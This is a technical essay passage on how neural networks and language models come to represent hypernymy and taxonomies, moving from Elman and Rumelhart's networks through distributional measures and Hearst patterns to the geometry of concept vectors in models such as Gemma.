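Hinton's network received facts one at a time, already divided into person, relationship and answer. Elman (1990) gave a network a stream of words without that help and trained it to predict the next word, as language models are trained to do now.

A program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", using a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,000 words, without marking where sentences ended. Each word had its own input unit, so the input for "cat" was no more like the input for "dog" than the input for "smash". The network's 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own activity from the previous step, which served as a memory. After six passes through the stream, the network's predictions closely matched the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average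 cosine of 0.916.

Elman next recorded the hidden units' activity every time a word occurred, and averaged the records for each word. A clustering program then joined the most similar averages into groups, and those groups into larger ones. The result was a tree:

```
words
├── verbs
│   ├── object required
│   ├── object optional
│   └── no object
└── nouns
    ├── animate
    │   ├── human
    │   └── animal
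    │       ├── large
    │       └── small
    └── inanimate
        ├── breakable
        ├── edible
        └── other
```

Elman called the hierarchy "soft". Categories are regions in the space of hidden activity, with larger regions for broader categories, and some words may lie near a boundary. This resembles Smolensky's view that a symbolic description is approximately true of a network.

The tree alone is limited evidence that the network learned categories. This kind of clustering program returns a tree for any data, including random numbers. Elman also reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging could create the clusters by itself. The hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words, so their averages would be similar even if the network had not learned that they belong together. The network's good predictions are better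 evidence that it had learned something about these classes.

The categories were also built into the data. The program that wrote the sentences chose its words from lists such as human nouns, fragile objects and food, and the network recovered those lists. That is a real achievement, because it never saw the labels, but everyday text is not generated from such tidy lists. The tree is also not yet a hypernymy hierarchy. It groups "cat" with "dog", but the vocabulary has no word "animal" for that group, so the network could not represent that a cat is an animal.

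### Rumelhart's network of living things

Around 1990, Rumelhart built a network that did include the more general words. McClelland and colleagues later used it to illustrate emergence, with questions such as what a canary can do. Rumelhart took his facts from a hierarchy of the kind Quillian had proposed. The network learned about eight living things: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Each has an input unit, which activates a layer whose patterns the network learns for itself. That layer and a unit for one of four relations (ISA, "is", "can" and "has") feed a second layer, which activates the answers.

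During training, the patterns for the eight things separate first into broad categories and then into narrower ones, with the robin and the canary among the last to separate. Timothy Rogers and McClelland attributed this order to properties that occur together. Things that move also tend to have skin and lack roots, so many facts shift the weights towards the same division, while few facts distinguish a robin from a canary.

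This network had help in forming its taxonomy, because Rumelhart trained it on the ISA relation, among others. For the input "canary" and ISA, the correct output included "canary", "bird", "animal" and "living thing". The training therefore supplied the distant links as well as the immediate ones, so the network's correct ISA answers are recall. It never had to infer that a canary is an animal from the fact that birds are animals. The order in which the patterns divide is more interesting because nobody programmed it, but the ISA facts might have produced it. Separating their effect from that of the other properties requires some mathematics.

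### Why the broad divisions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained the order of learning by means of the singular value decomposition. This is a way of writing any table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Consider four items and seven properties, with no category names among them:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
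|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Y is this table, its decomposition is

$$Y=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each v_k is a pattern over the items, each u_k is the matching pattern over the properties, and the singular value s_k measures how strongly the pattern is present in the table. The patterns over the items come from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, the two animals share two, the two plants share two, and an animal shares only "grows" with a plant:

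$$Y^{T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, gives the same pattern three times as large. The singular value for that contrast is therefore √3. The same calculation gives the singular values for the other patterns.

Now take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so that its output is W₂W₁x. Each item has its own input unit, and training reduces the squared error in small steps. If the weights start very small and line up with the patterns of the table, each pattern develops separately. Its strength in the network, a, is the product of a weight b in the first layer and a weight c in the second, and the two weights change as follows:

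$$\frac{db}{dt}=c\,(s-bc),\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=b\,(s-bc)$$

If b and c start out equal they stay equal, and the strength a = bc obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a)$$

While a is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half of its final value at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

A larger singular value makes this time shorter. With a starting strength of 0.001, the four patterns develop in this order:

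| Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | What it expresses | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | what the items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | oak against rose | 1 | 3.5 |

For example, when the network has learned only the first pattern, its output for the canary is the average of all four items. "Grows" has the value 1, "moves" and "has roots" have ½ each, and the remaining properties have ¼ each. Adding the second pattern raises "moves" to 1 and lowers "has roots" to 0, but "flies" and "swims" are both ½, so the output describes an animal in general. Only the third pattern raises "flies" to 1 and lowers "swims" to 0.

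This order depends on the hidden layer. In a network that connects input directly to output, as the past-tense model does, the corresponding equation is da/dt = s − a, so every pattern reaches half its strength at the same time, whatever its singular value. With a hidden layer, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones.

The example also shows that a network can learn categories without ISA statements, from properties that are themselves arranged like a tree. The division into animals and plants appears although no row of the table names either category. Adding the rows "is an animal" and "is a plant" speeds up this division, raising its singular value from √3 to √5 and shortening its time from 2.2 to 1.7, but the canary and the salmon separate no sooner than before.

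This order depends on how the properties are distributed among the items. If four more properties are added that only the canary has and four that only the salmon has, the singular value for canary against salmon rises to about 2.24, while the one for animals against plants rises only to about 2.04. The network then learns the narrow distinction first. It starts with whichever distinction separates the items on the most properties, which in a well-balanced taxonomy is the broadest one. The mathematics applies exactly only to networks without nonlinear functions, so for Rumelhart's network and for language models it is only a suggestive analogy.

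### Items outside the training data

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, argued that networks of this kind do not extend a relation to items outside the space of their training examples. His best-known illustration is a network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 1010 paired with 1010, and 0110 with 0110, expect 1111 to go with 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110.

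Hinton's equation for the change in a weight shows why. The change is proportional to y_i, the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The input unit for the last digit was never active in training, so its weights never changed, and the output unit for that digit learned to stay off. Copying the other digits correctly does not help, because each output unit learns its own weights. The network has learned several separate facts about digits rather than a rule such as "the output equals the input", which has a variable that any number can fill.

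The same problem arises with a taxonomy. If a fifth input unit, for "robin", is added to the network for canary, salmon, oak and rose after training, its weights start out random. Even if the network has learned that its animals move, it cannot apply this to the robin, because nothing connects the robin to the other animals.

Connectionists have replied that this depends on giving each item its own unit. If the input describes a robin by its feathers, beak and size, most of the units involved have already been active for other birds, so the robin lies inside the training space. The past-tense network produced "wept" in this way, because "weep" shares sounds with "keep" and "sleep". This is a good reply about robins but a weaker one to Marcus, whose point was about rules that apply regardless of content, because a feature can also be new, as the last binary digit is.

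Rumelhart's network suggests a different reply, that a new item needs a little learning of its own. Rumelhart added an input unit for a sparrow and taught the network only that a sparrow is a bird and an animal. This gave the sparrow a pattern close to those of the robin and the canary, and because of that similarity the network also produced the outputs for having wings and being able to fly. The result looks very much like property inheritance, since one statement about category membership brought several properties with it. The method would not work for a new property of birds in general, because a new output unit would have untrained weights and the network would first have to learn the property from particular birds.

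Marcus's objection therefore holds for networks that have a separate unit for each item and get no further training, but it doesn't establish a limit on networks in general. When their training vocabulary was large enough, Li and Webb's small transformers handled familiar words in roles those words had never had in training, which is part of what Marcus demanded. A word with an untrained vector is still a problem unless the surrounding text indicates how to treat it, as in "a muffelet is a kind of dog".

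### From prepared facts to raw text

Apart from Elman's network, these models learned from material that people had already analysed. In ordinary text, the relation between two things is often not named, and a sentence may mention several things at once.

Prepared facts are also complete. When the table has a 0 for "canary" and "has roots", training pushes the network's output for that pair toward 0. Writers seldom mention that canaries have no roots, and they may not mention that canaries have skin either, because readers already know it. A network trained to treat every unmentioned property as absent would be wrong about the skin. Text also differs from prepared facts in the order and frequency of its examples, which writers don't choose to suit a learner. Rumelhart and McClelland's learning curve shows how much a designer's choice of examples can affect a result.

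Perhaps the largest difference between Rumelhart's network and a language model is in how they handle category names. In Rumelhart's network, "canary" is an input and "animal" is an output, so the direction of the relation is built into the design. A language model represents both words with the same kind of vector and has to learn from how they are used which is more general.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) argue that earlier theories of supervised learning do not apply to word embeddings because those theories leave out the structure of the data distribution. Embedding models are indeed not given a table of properties. But part of the mathematics still applies, since the leading eigenvectors of a suitable table of word co-occurrences also run from broad divisions to narrow ones. Their proof derives the tree from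 the assumption that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, rather than from a list of properties.

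## What signs of "is a" relations does text contain?

If a language model learns a taxonomy from ordinary text, the text must contain traces of it. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that it does. In a passage quoted by Cao and colleagues, he observes that "oculist" and "lawyer" share some contexts but not others, and that the difference in their contexts roughly matches the difference in their meaning. Linguists now call this idea the distributional hypothesis.

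Harris's claim concerns how much two words differ, not how they are related. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, points out that the claim doesn't specify which facts about a word's surroundings to collect or which differences in meaning they reveal. Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, started from a program that listed the 40 words most similar in use to each of 30 nouns. In over 47% of the pairs, such as "warplane" and "bomb" or "match" and "winner", neither word implied the other.

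Sahlgren separates two kinds of evidence that researchers had often treated as interchangeable. Some words, such as "hermetically" and "sealed", occur together, and a program can find them by counting pairs. Others, such as "hungry" and "thirsty", can replace each other in a sentence like "the wolf is hungry". A program can find these by comparing the contexts each word appears in, even if the two never occur together. Text also contains more direct evidence in sentences that state an "is a" relation, such as "owls are birds".

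### Counting pairs

Suppose that "owl" occurs in 100 of 10,000 sentences, "bird" in 500, and both together in 40. If the words were independent, they would share about 5 sentences. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual frequency divided by the expected one:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log_2\frac{40}{5}=3$$

A high PMI shows that two words occur together more often than chance predicts, but "dog" and "bone" might score as high as "dog" and "animal". PMI is also symmetric, like cosine, so it does not show which word is the hypernym.

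Nazar and Renau, in *A co-occurrence taxonomy from a general language corpus*, looked for an asymmetry that PMI does not capture. In one example, 40% of the sentences about owls mention birds, but only 8% of the sentences about birds mention owls. They expected most hyponyms to co-occur with their hypernyms in this one-sided way, and tested the idea on about 120 million words of Spanish Wikipedia. For each noun, their program listed other nouns that occurred unusually often nearby and drew an arrow to each. It then repeated this for the nouns on the list, and proposed the noun with the most incoming arrows as the hypernym. The word for "moped" occurred only 13 times and had no direct arrow to "vehicle", but it had arrows to "motorbike" and "bicycle", which both had arrows to "vehicle".

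When the program had 50 nouns to classify, 83% of its answers were right. With 200 nouns, 37% were right, or 55% when it could use more sentences per word. It classified rum as a character because the Spanish word for rum, *ron*, is also the name of Harry Potter's friend. It often chose a neighbour in the tree instead of a hypernym, for example calling a truck a kind of tram. The scoring was also generous, since it accepted "biology" as a category for fleas.

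Word frequency may also explain the asymmetry. In the example, 40% is five times 8%, and "bird" is five times as common as "owl". The two ratios always match because both percentages count the same 40 shared sentences, so comparing the percentages shows only which word is more common. Nazar and Renau's program does more than this, since it discounts words that are common everywhere, but frequency is a serious rival explanation for any measure of direction. In a 2004 test by Julie Weeds and colleagues, which Geffet and Dagan report, choosing the more frequent word as the hypernym was right 70% of the time. This method fails for pairs such as "dog" and "mammal", where people use the specific word more.

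### Comparing contexts

If every owl is a bird, then whatever people can say of an owl they should also be able to say of a bird. Geffet and Dagan turned this thought into two distributional inclusion hypotheses. They used a relation slightly broader than hypernymy, lexical entailment, which also covers synonyms and some parts. The hypotheses are:

- If word v entails word w, then all the characteristic contexts of v also occur with w.
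- If all the characteristic contexts of v also occur with w, then v entails w.

A context here includes grammar, for example being the subject of "flies". The table gives invented counts for six verbs with "owl" or "bird" as their subject:

| Verb | owl | bird |
|---|---|---|
| flies | 8 | 30 |
| nests | 5 | 20 |
| hunts | 4 | 5 |
| hoots | 3 | 0 |
| sings | 0 | 30 |
| migrates | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 100 |

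A score that Weeds and colleagues introduced measures how much of x's use falls in contexts that y shares:

$$\text{WeedsPrec}(x\to y)=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,x\cap y}x[c]}{\sum_{c\,\in\,x}x[c]}$$

where x[c] is the count of x in context c. For "owl" in "bird" the score is (8 + 5 + 4)/20 = 0.85. For "bird" in "owl" it is (30 + 20 + 5)/100 = 0.55. The higher score correctly makes "bird" the hypernym. On real text the advantage was slight. In the 2004 test, the method found the right direction 71% of the time, one point better than frequency.

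Geffet and Dagan tested their hypotheses on 400 ordered pairs of nouns. They took each noun's typical contexts from news text and searched the web for any that seemed to be missing from the other noun. Of the 113 pairs where one word entailed the other, 97 (86%) passed the inclusion test. Most of the exceptions came from words with several meanings. "Capital" can mean a town, but people write "capital flow" and not "town flow". When the researchers separated the meanings by hand, 111 of the 113 pairs passed.

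The converse held less often. Of the 139 pairs that passed the inclusion test, only 97 (70%) were cases of entailment, and separating the words' meanings hardly helped. For example, the tested contexts of "valley", such as an attack in a valley or a valley's industry, also suit "town", though a valley is not a town. A vague word such as "element" fits almost any context. These failures are the bigger problem for a learner, because it has to infer the relation from the contexts it sees.

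Another difficulty is that writers choose the specific word where the context is specific, even if a more general word would also be true. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, note that hardly anyone writes "the vertebrate barks", although dogs are vertebrates. The toy table has no hooting birds for the same reason. Shwartz and colleagues also tried the reverse hypothesis, that a hyponym takes all its hypernym's contexts, since an owl also eats and lives. It separated hypernyms perfectly from unrelated words, but gave inconsistent results otherwise.

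A later measure, invCL, also checks that the hypernym has contexts that the hyponym lacks:

$$\text{CL}(x\to y)=\frac{\sum_c\min(x[c],y[c])}{\sum_c x[c]}$$

$$\text{invCL}(x\to y)=\sqrt{\text{CL}(x\to y)\,\big(1-\text{CL}(y\to x)\big)}$$

In the table, CL is 17/20 from owl to bird and 17/100 from bird to owl, so invCL is 0.84 in the correct direction and 0.16 in the other. With raw counts, however, a word can score as more general just because it is more common. If people wrote about owls ten times as often, in exactly the same contexts, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.63, and "owl" would wrongly be identified as the hypernym.

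### Measuring generality

Other researchers asked how informative a word's contexts are. "Hoots" occurs almost only with owls, while "eats" occurs with every animal. Entropy measures this spread. It is 0 for a context that only one word takes, and 3 bits for a context that eight words share equally. The measure SLQS takes the median entropy, E, of a word's most typical contexts and compares two words:

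$$\text{SLQS}(x\to y)=1-\frac{E_x}{E_y}$$

If E is 2 bits for "owl" and 2.5 bits for "bird", the score is 0.2 from "owl" to "bird" and −0.25 from "bird" to "owl". A positive score means the second word is more general. But "vehicle" would also score as more general than "owl", so SLQS needs a separate measure of whether the two words are related.

Shwartz and colleagues compared many such measures on four datasets and found no overall winner. The best choice depended on which other relation the program had to exclude:

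- SLQS worked reasonably well against synonyms and opposites, because neither word in those pairs is more general. Opposites were still the hardest to exclude.
- Inclusion worked best against parts and wholes, provided the contexts included grammar. Cars and wheels turn up near the same words but do different things.

Even good scores could come from the choice of test pairs. SLQS seemed to distinguish hypernyms from wholes in the BLESS dataset because the wholes there were specific things such as goldfish. It did worse on another dataset, which could contain pairs such as "eye" and "animal", because "animal" is more general than "eye".

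### Learning the wrong lesson

Each of these measures applies a formula chosen in advance. The alternative was to train a classifier on labelled pairs to detect the relation from the vectors of both words. Shwartz and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind that distinguished hypernyms from random nouns almost perfectly.

Omer Levy and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that such classifiers do not learn the relation. Words like "animal" are the hypernym in many training pairs, so a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that ends in "animal", a shortcut they called lexical memorisation. They found performance fell sharply when the training and test pairs had no words in common. Shwartz and colleagues objected that this test left too little training data, and with more data they found no dramatic fall.

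Shwartz and colleagues' next test, however, supported the main criticism. They added 139 false pairs made by swapping hypernyms, such as "rifle, animal" and "salmon, weapon", and the classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision on its 100 top-ranked pairs (1 if all are correct) fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The score for a measure that combined inclusion with cosine rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. Having seen "device" in training, it could recognise "appliance" as the same sort of word, which explains its success with new vocabulary.

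The design of the classifier made some of these errors unavoidable. It placed the two vectors side by side and gave each number a weight, so its score has the form

$$s(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y+k$$

and it accepts a pair when s is positive. Each word contributes separately, so swapping the hypernyms leaves the total unchanged:

$$s(\text{rifle},\text{animal})+s(\text{salmon},\text{weapon})=s(\text{rifle},\text{weapon})+s(\text{salmon},\text{animal})$$

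If the classifier accepts both true pairs on the right, the total is positive, so it must accept at least one false pair on the left, however it is trained. A bilinear score avoids this problem because it multiplies the two vectors together. Anyone who probes a language model for hypernymy has to take the same precautions, or the probe may detect only that "animal" is the sort of word that has hyponyms.

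### Sentences that state the relation

Most readers have never heard of a Bambara ndang. From the phrase "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang", they can tell that it is a kind of bow lute, even if they have only a vague idea of what a bow lute is. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, collected six phrasings that work this way, with X as the hyponym and Y as the hypernym:

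| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Y such as X | birds such as owls |
| such Y as X | such authors as Shakespeare |
| X or other Y | bruises or other injuries |
| X and other Y | temples and other civic buildings |
| Y, including X | common-law countries, including Canada |
| Y, especially X | European countries, especially France |

Unlike PMI and inclusion, which need many sentences, these patterns can show an "is a" relation in just one. The phrasing itself also gives the direction, since "birds such as owls" is normal English and "owls such as birds" is not. Hearst found some of the patterns by taking a known pair, such as England and country, and looking at the words between them wherever they occurred together. She had little success using the same method for parts and wholes, because the phrasings she found could also express other relations.

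Explicit statements are reliable but scarce. In 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia, Hearst's program found 7,067 sentences containing "such as", but these gave only 152 relations between nouns without modifiers. WordNet contained both words for 106 of them and already listed 61 of those relations. Some of the other 45 pointed to gaps in WordNet. But the program also extracted the relations that a king is an institution and that an aircraft is a target, which are true only in certain passages. The number of relations a learner can find this way also depends heavily on the text. Twenty million words of the *New York Times* gave just 46, roughly an eighth of the encyclopedia's rate.

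### Patterns against contexts

By 2018 researchers had shifted their attention to context measures, largely because patterns miss so many pairs. Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018) went back to patterns in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, this time using far more text. They ran an extended set of patterns over Wikipedia and a large news archive and extracted about 431,000 different pairs.

They handled the missing pairs by smoothing. They put the PMI values of the extracted pairs in a table and kept only its strongest components, using the same singular value decomposition that explains why small networks learn broad divisions first. Words with similar entries then get similar vectors. If owls appear in the text as both birds and animals, but robins appear only as birds, the smoothed table will tend to give "robin, animal" a fairly high score too.

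In *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Le, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied a different geometry, hyperbolic space, to the same extracted pairs. The table compares the main methods. Detection means ranking true pairs above false ones, and it is measured by average precision over the whole list. Direction means identifying which word in a true pair is the hypernym.

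| Method | Detection, BLESS | Detection, LEDS | Direction, BLESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Inclusion (WeedsPrec) | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Generality (SLQS with cosine) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Pattern counts | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Pattern PMI, smoothed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Patterns in hyperbolic space | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A random ranking would score about 0.09 for detection on BLESS, so the context measures were not much better than chance there. On LEDS, inclusion slightly beat smoothed patterns. The false pairs in LEDS are random combinations of words, while those in BLESS include parts and neighbours in the tree. Context measures can evidently detect that two words are related, but patterns are much better at identifying the relation.

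In the direction column, cosine scores zero because it always ties, and a tie counts as an error. Pattern counts reach only 0.46, largely because pairs that never occur in a pattern also tie. Smoothing more than doubles that score by extending the direction found in some pairs to others with similar words. The best results therefore came from combining explicit statements with similarity.

### A space shaped like a tree

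The smoothed table still contains contradictions. Words with several meanings can even produce circles in the extracted pairs. In one of them, an area is a spot, a spot is a commercial, a commercial is a promotion, and a promotion is an area. Le and colleagues wanted vectors that would rule this out, so they placed the words in hyperbolic space. One way to picture this space is as a disc in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge:

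$$d(u,v)=\cosh^{-1}\!\left(1+\frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Two points that are each 0.95 of the way from the centre to the edge, and at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, are about 6.6 apart. The route between them through the centre is only slightly longer, at about 7.3. This resembles a tree, where the path between two twigs runs back through the branch they share. General words can lie near the centre and specific words near the edge.

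Each word also has a cone that opens outwards, and the words whose points lie inside it count as that word's hyponyms. If one word lies inside another's cone, the first word's whole cone does too, so transitivity follows from the geometry. The system inferred that a male horse is an equine, which was not among the extracted pairs, from "male horse, horse" and "horse, equine". The smoothed table failed to make this inference.

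Le and colleagues also tried to reconstruct WordNet's hierarchy of animals. They tested links that were missing from the extracted pairs but followed from them by transitivity. With hyperbolic vectors, the correct link ranked about 4th on average among false ones. With the better of the two smoothed tables, it ranked about 11th. The hyperbolic vectors had 20 numbers each, while the best smoothed ones had 300.

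This shows that the extracted relations fit a tree well, but not that a tree emerges by itself, because the designers chose a tree-like space. The choice of sentences also mattered more than the geometry. Another group had put vectors based on ordinary co-occurrence into hyperbolic space and recognised hypernyms with 65% accuracy, while Le and colleagues reached 91% with pairs from patterns.

### What a model could learn about direction

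These programs predate today's language models and are now mainly of interest as measurements of what text contains. A language model isn't given a list of patterns and doesn't need one. After "owls and other", the next word is likely to be "birds", and after "birds and other" it may be "animals" but is very unlikely to be "owls". A model that predicts such words well has learned something about which of them is more general. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, consider it conceivable that language models learn both Hearst's patterns and the inclusion of contexts.

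Next-word prediction also uses pair counts and shared contexts together. Cao and colleagues point out that Sahlgren's theory, which treats them separately, does not cover this case. The combination could matter for the same reason that smoothing did. Explicit statements give the clearest evidence of direction, meaning which word is the hypernym, but most true pairs, such as "long-tailed macaque" and "entity", never appear in one. Similar contexts can make it possible to infer the direction of unstated pairs from stated ones. In principle, then, text contains enough information to recover much of a taxonomy, including its direction.

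Researchers can test whether language models depend on explicit "is a" statements by deleting those sentences from the training text. On their own, counts of how often two words occur together give little information beyond word frequency about which word names the broader category. Nava and Wyart's mathematical theory still derives a tree-like arrangement of word vectors from these counts.

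## Why would word co-occurrence produce a tree-shaped geometry?

Researchers found a tree-like arrangement in a language model's vectors before anyone derived one from word counts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. They argue that the vectors must be arranged this way so that adding one of them can change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart argue that the statistics of text would produce nearly the same arrangement even if it served no such purpose.

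### Concepts at right angles

Park and colleagues begin with the formula for next-word probabilities. Adding a vector ℓ to the model's output vector changes the score of each word w by ℓ · u_w. In their definition, ℓ represents the concept "animal" if adding it makes animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. Adding ℓ must also not change the probabilities for any concept that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the next word is English or French.

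Three words with invented vectors show what this requires:

| Word | Unembedding | Change in score from adding animal, (1, 0, 0) | Change in score from adding bird, (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 1, 0) | +1 | +2 |
| dog | (1, −1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| rose | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector multiplies the odds of "owl" against "rose" by about 2.7. It multiplies the odds of "dog" against "rose" by the same amount, so the odds of "owl" against "dog" don't change. The step from animal to bird is (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector is zero, so the two are at right angles (orthogonal). If the step had a component along the animal vector, adding the animal vector would also change the odds of birds against other animals, and it would no longer represent "animal" alone.

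Park and colleagues prove this for any concepts that have such vectors. They also prove that each step down a hierarchy is orthogonal to the step before it. They do not explain why training would give a model such vectors.

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding from every word's vector, then stretch the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening. A matching change to the output vectors keeps the model's probabilities the same, so its behaviour can't determine which coordinates to use. When the researchers subtracted the average without whitening, the right angles disappeared.

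They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. A category's words include those of every category below it, so "dog" counts towards both mammal and animal. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Held-out members scored near the predicted 1, and random words near the predicted 0. The cosine between a category's vector and the step to a category just below it was close to zero across the hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

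Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the vector that leads from plant to animal. The log odds of an animal word against a plant word rise by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, but the change has a standard deviation of 1.22 across pairs, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a single pair by more than three. Under the softmax formula, the change for each pair is the same in every context and equals a product of two vectors, so the calculation measures the geometry a second time rather than testing the model's behaviour.

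### How much of this is automatic?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles are a trivial consequence of whitening and the number of dimensions. The critics repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated objects, then with random unembeddings not taken from a trained model, and got much the same results.

The critics' simplest example has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all orthogonal and have length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, its dot products with the lant vector and with itself are both 1/3. The difference between the lant and blegg vectors is therefore exactly orthogonal to the blegg vector, even though the categories are nonsense. (The critics add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a dot product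 of −2, but their point still holds with averages.) Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But two random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of typically about 0.02.

The critics also plotted words for joy against the concept of sadness and found them spread around zero, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. In a reply, Park pointed out that this plot did not use a vector for joy at all. With vectors for both, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from a right angle. Park accepted that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the second version added them:

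- When a random category replaces the true parent, the cosine is far from zero. High dimension alone therefore does not produce the result.
- When the researchers shuffle the vectors among the words, the right angles remain. The words for mammals are still a subset of the words for animals, and this is enough.
- When they also draw a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the right angles disappear for shuffled vectors but remain for Gemma's own.

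The second result follows from arithmetic if a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, which Park and colleagues say is similar to their more elaborate estimate. If subcategories divide up a category's words, the steps from the category's vector to theirs, weighted by subcategory size, add up to zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The weighted dot products of those steps with the category's vector also add up to zero, so the right angles hold on average whatever the vectors are. They are evidence about the model only if they hold for each subcategory separately, and random vectors pass that test too because they are all alike.

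Sampling the two categories separately breaks this balance. If a child category contains half of its parent's words, and all the words have unrelated vectors of equal length, averages from separate 70% samples give an expected cosine of about −0.24. This is close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for their shuffled vectors. With Gemma's actual vectors, the cosine stays near zero because the words in a real category share a large component, which sampling barely changes. The remaining finding is that animal words share a component, and that birds, fish and mammals have it to about the same degree. This is less than the critics' opponents first claimed, but it isn't trivial and needs an explanation.

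### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart's explanation starts with word2vec, a much simpler system than a language model. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in 2013. It gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until those of words that occur near each other have larger products than those of randomly chosen pairs. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed a year later that this amounts to factorising a table of PMI values, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. Factorising the table means finding short vectors whose products reproduce its entries as closely as possible.

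Nava and Wyart use a variant of the table from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Its entry for words i and j is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}=\frac{2(R-1)}{R+1},\qquad R=\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where R is how many times more often the words co-occur than chance predicts. The entry is 0 when R is 1, and it always lies between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, "owl" and "bird" shared 40 sentences where chance predicted 5, so R is 8 and M is 1.56. PMI with natural logarithms would be 2.08. The two measures nearly agree when R is close to 1.

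Training then comes down to finding a matrix W, with one row per word, that makes

$$\lVert WW^{T}-M\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words that stays the same, apart from its scale, when M multiplies it, and the eigenvalue is the change of scale. Each number in a word's vector is the word's value in one of these patterns times the square root of the eigenvalue. If there is room for only d numbers, the vectors keep the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. The geometry of the vectors therefore follows from the eigenvectors of a table of counts.

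Nava and Wyart's main assumption is that M depends only on the number of WordNet links between two words, apart from fluctuations, which they ignore. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs of nouns up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight. Their noun list contains dictionary forms, so "bird" counts but "birds" generally does not. Phrases like "birds such as owls" therefore contribute little, and the counts mostly reflect nouns that happen to occur near each other.

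On average, M falls roughly exponentially with distance, and the fitted curve is

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

The last column of this table converts the curve back into co-occurrence:

| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 | about 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
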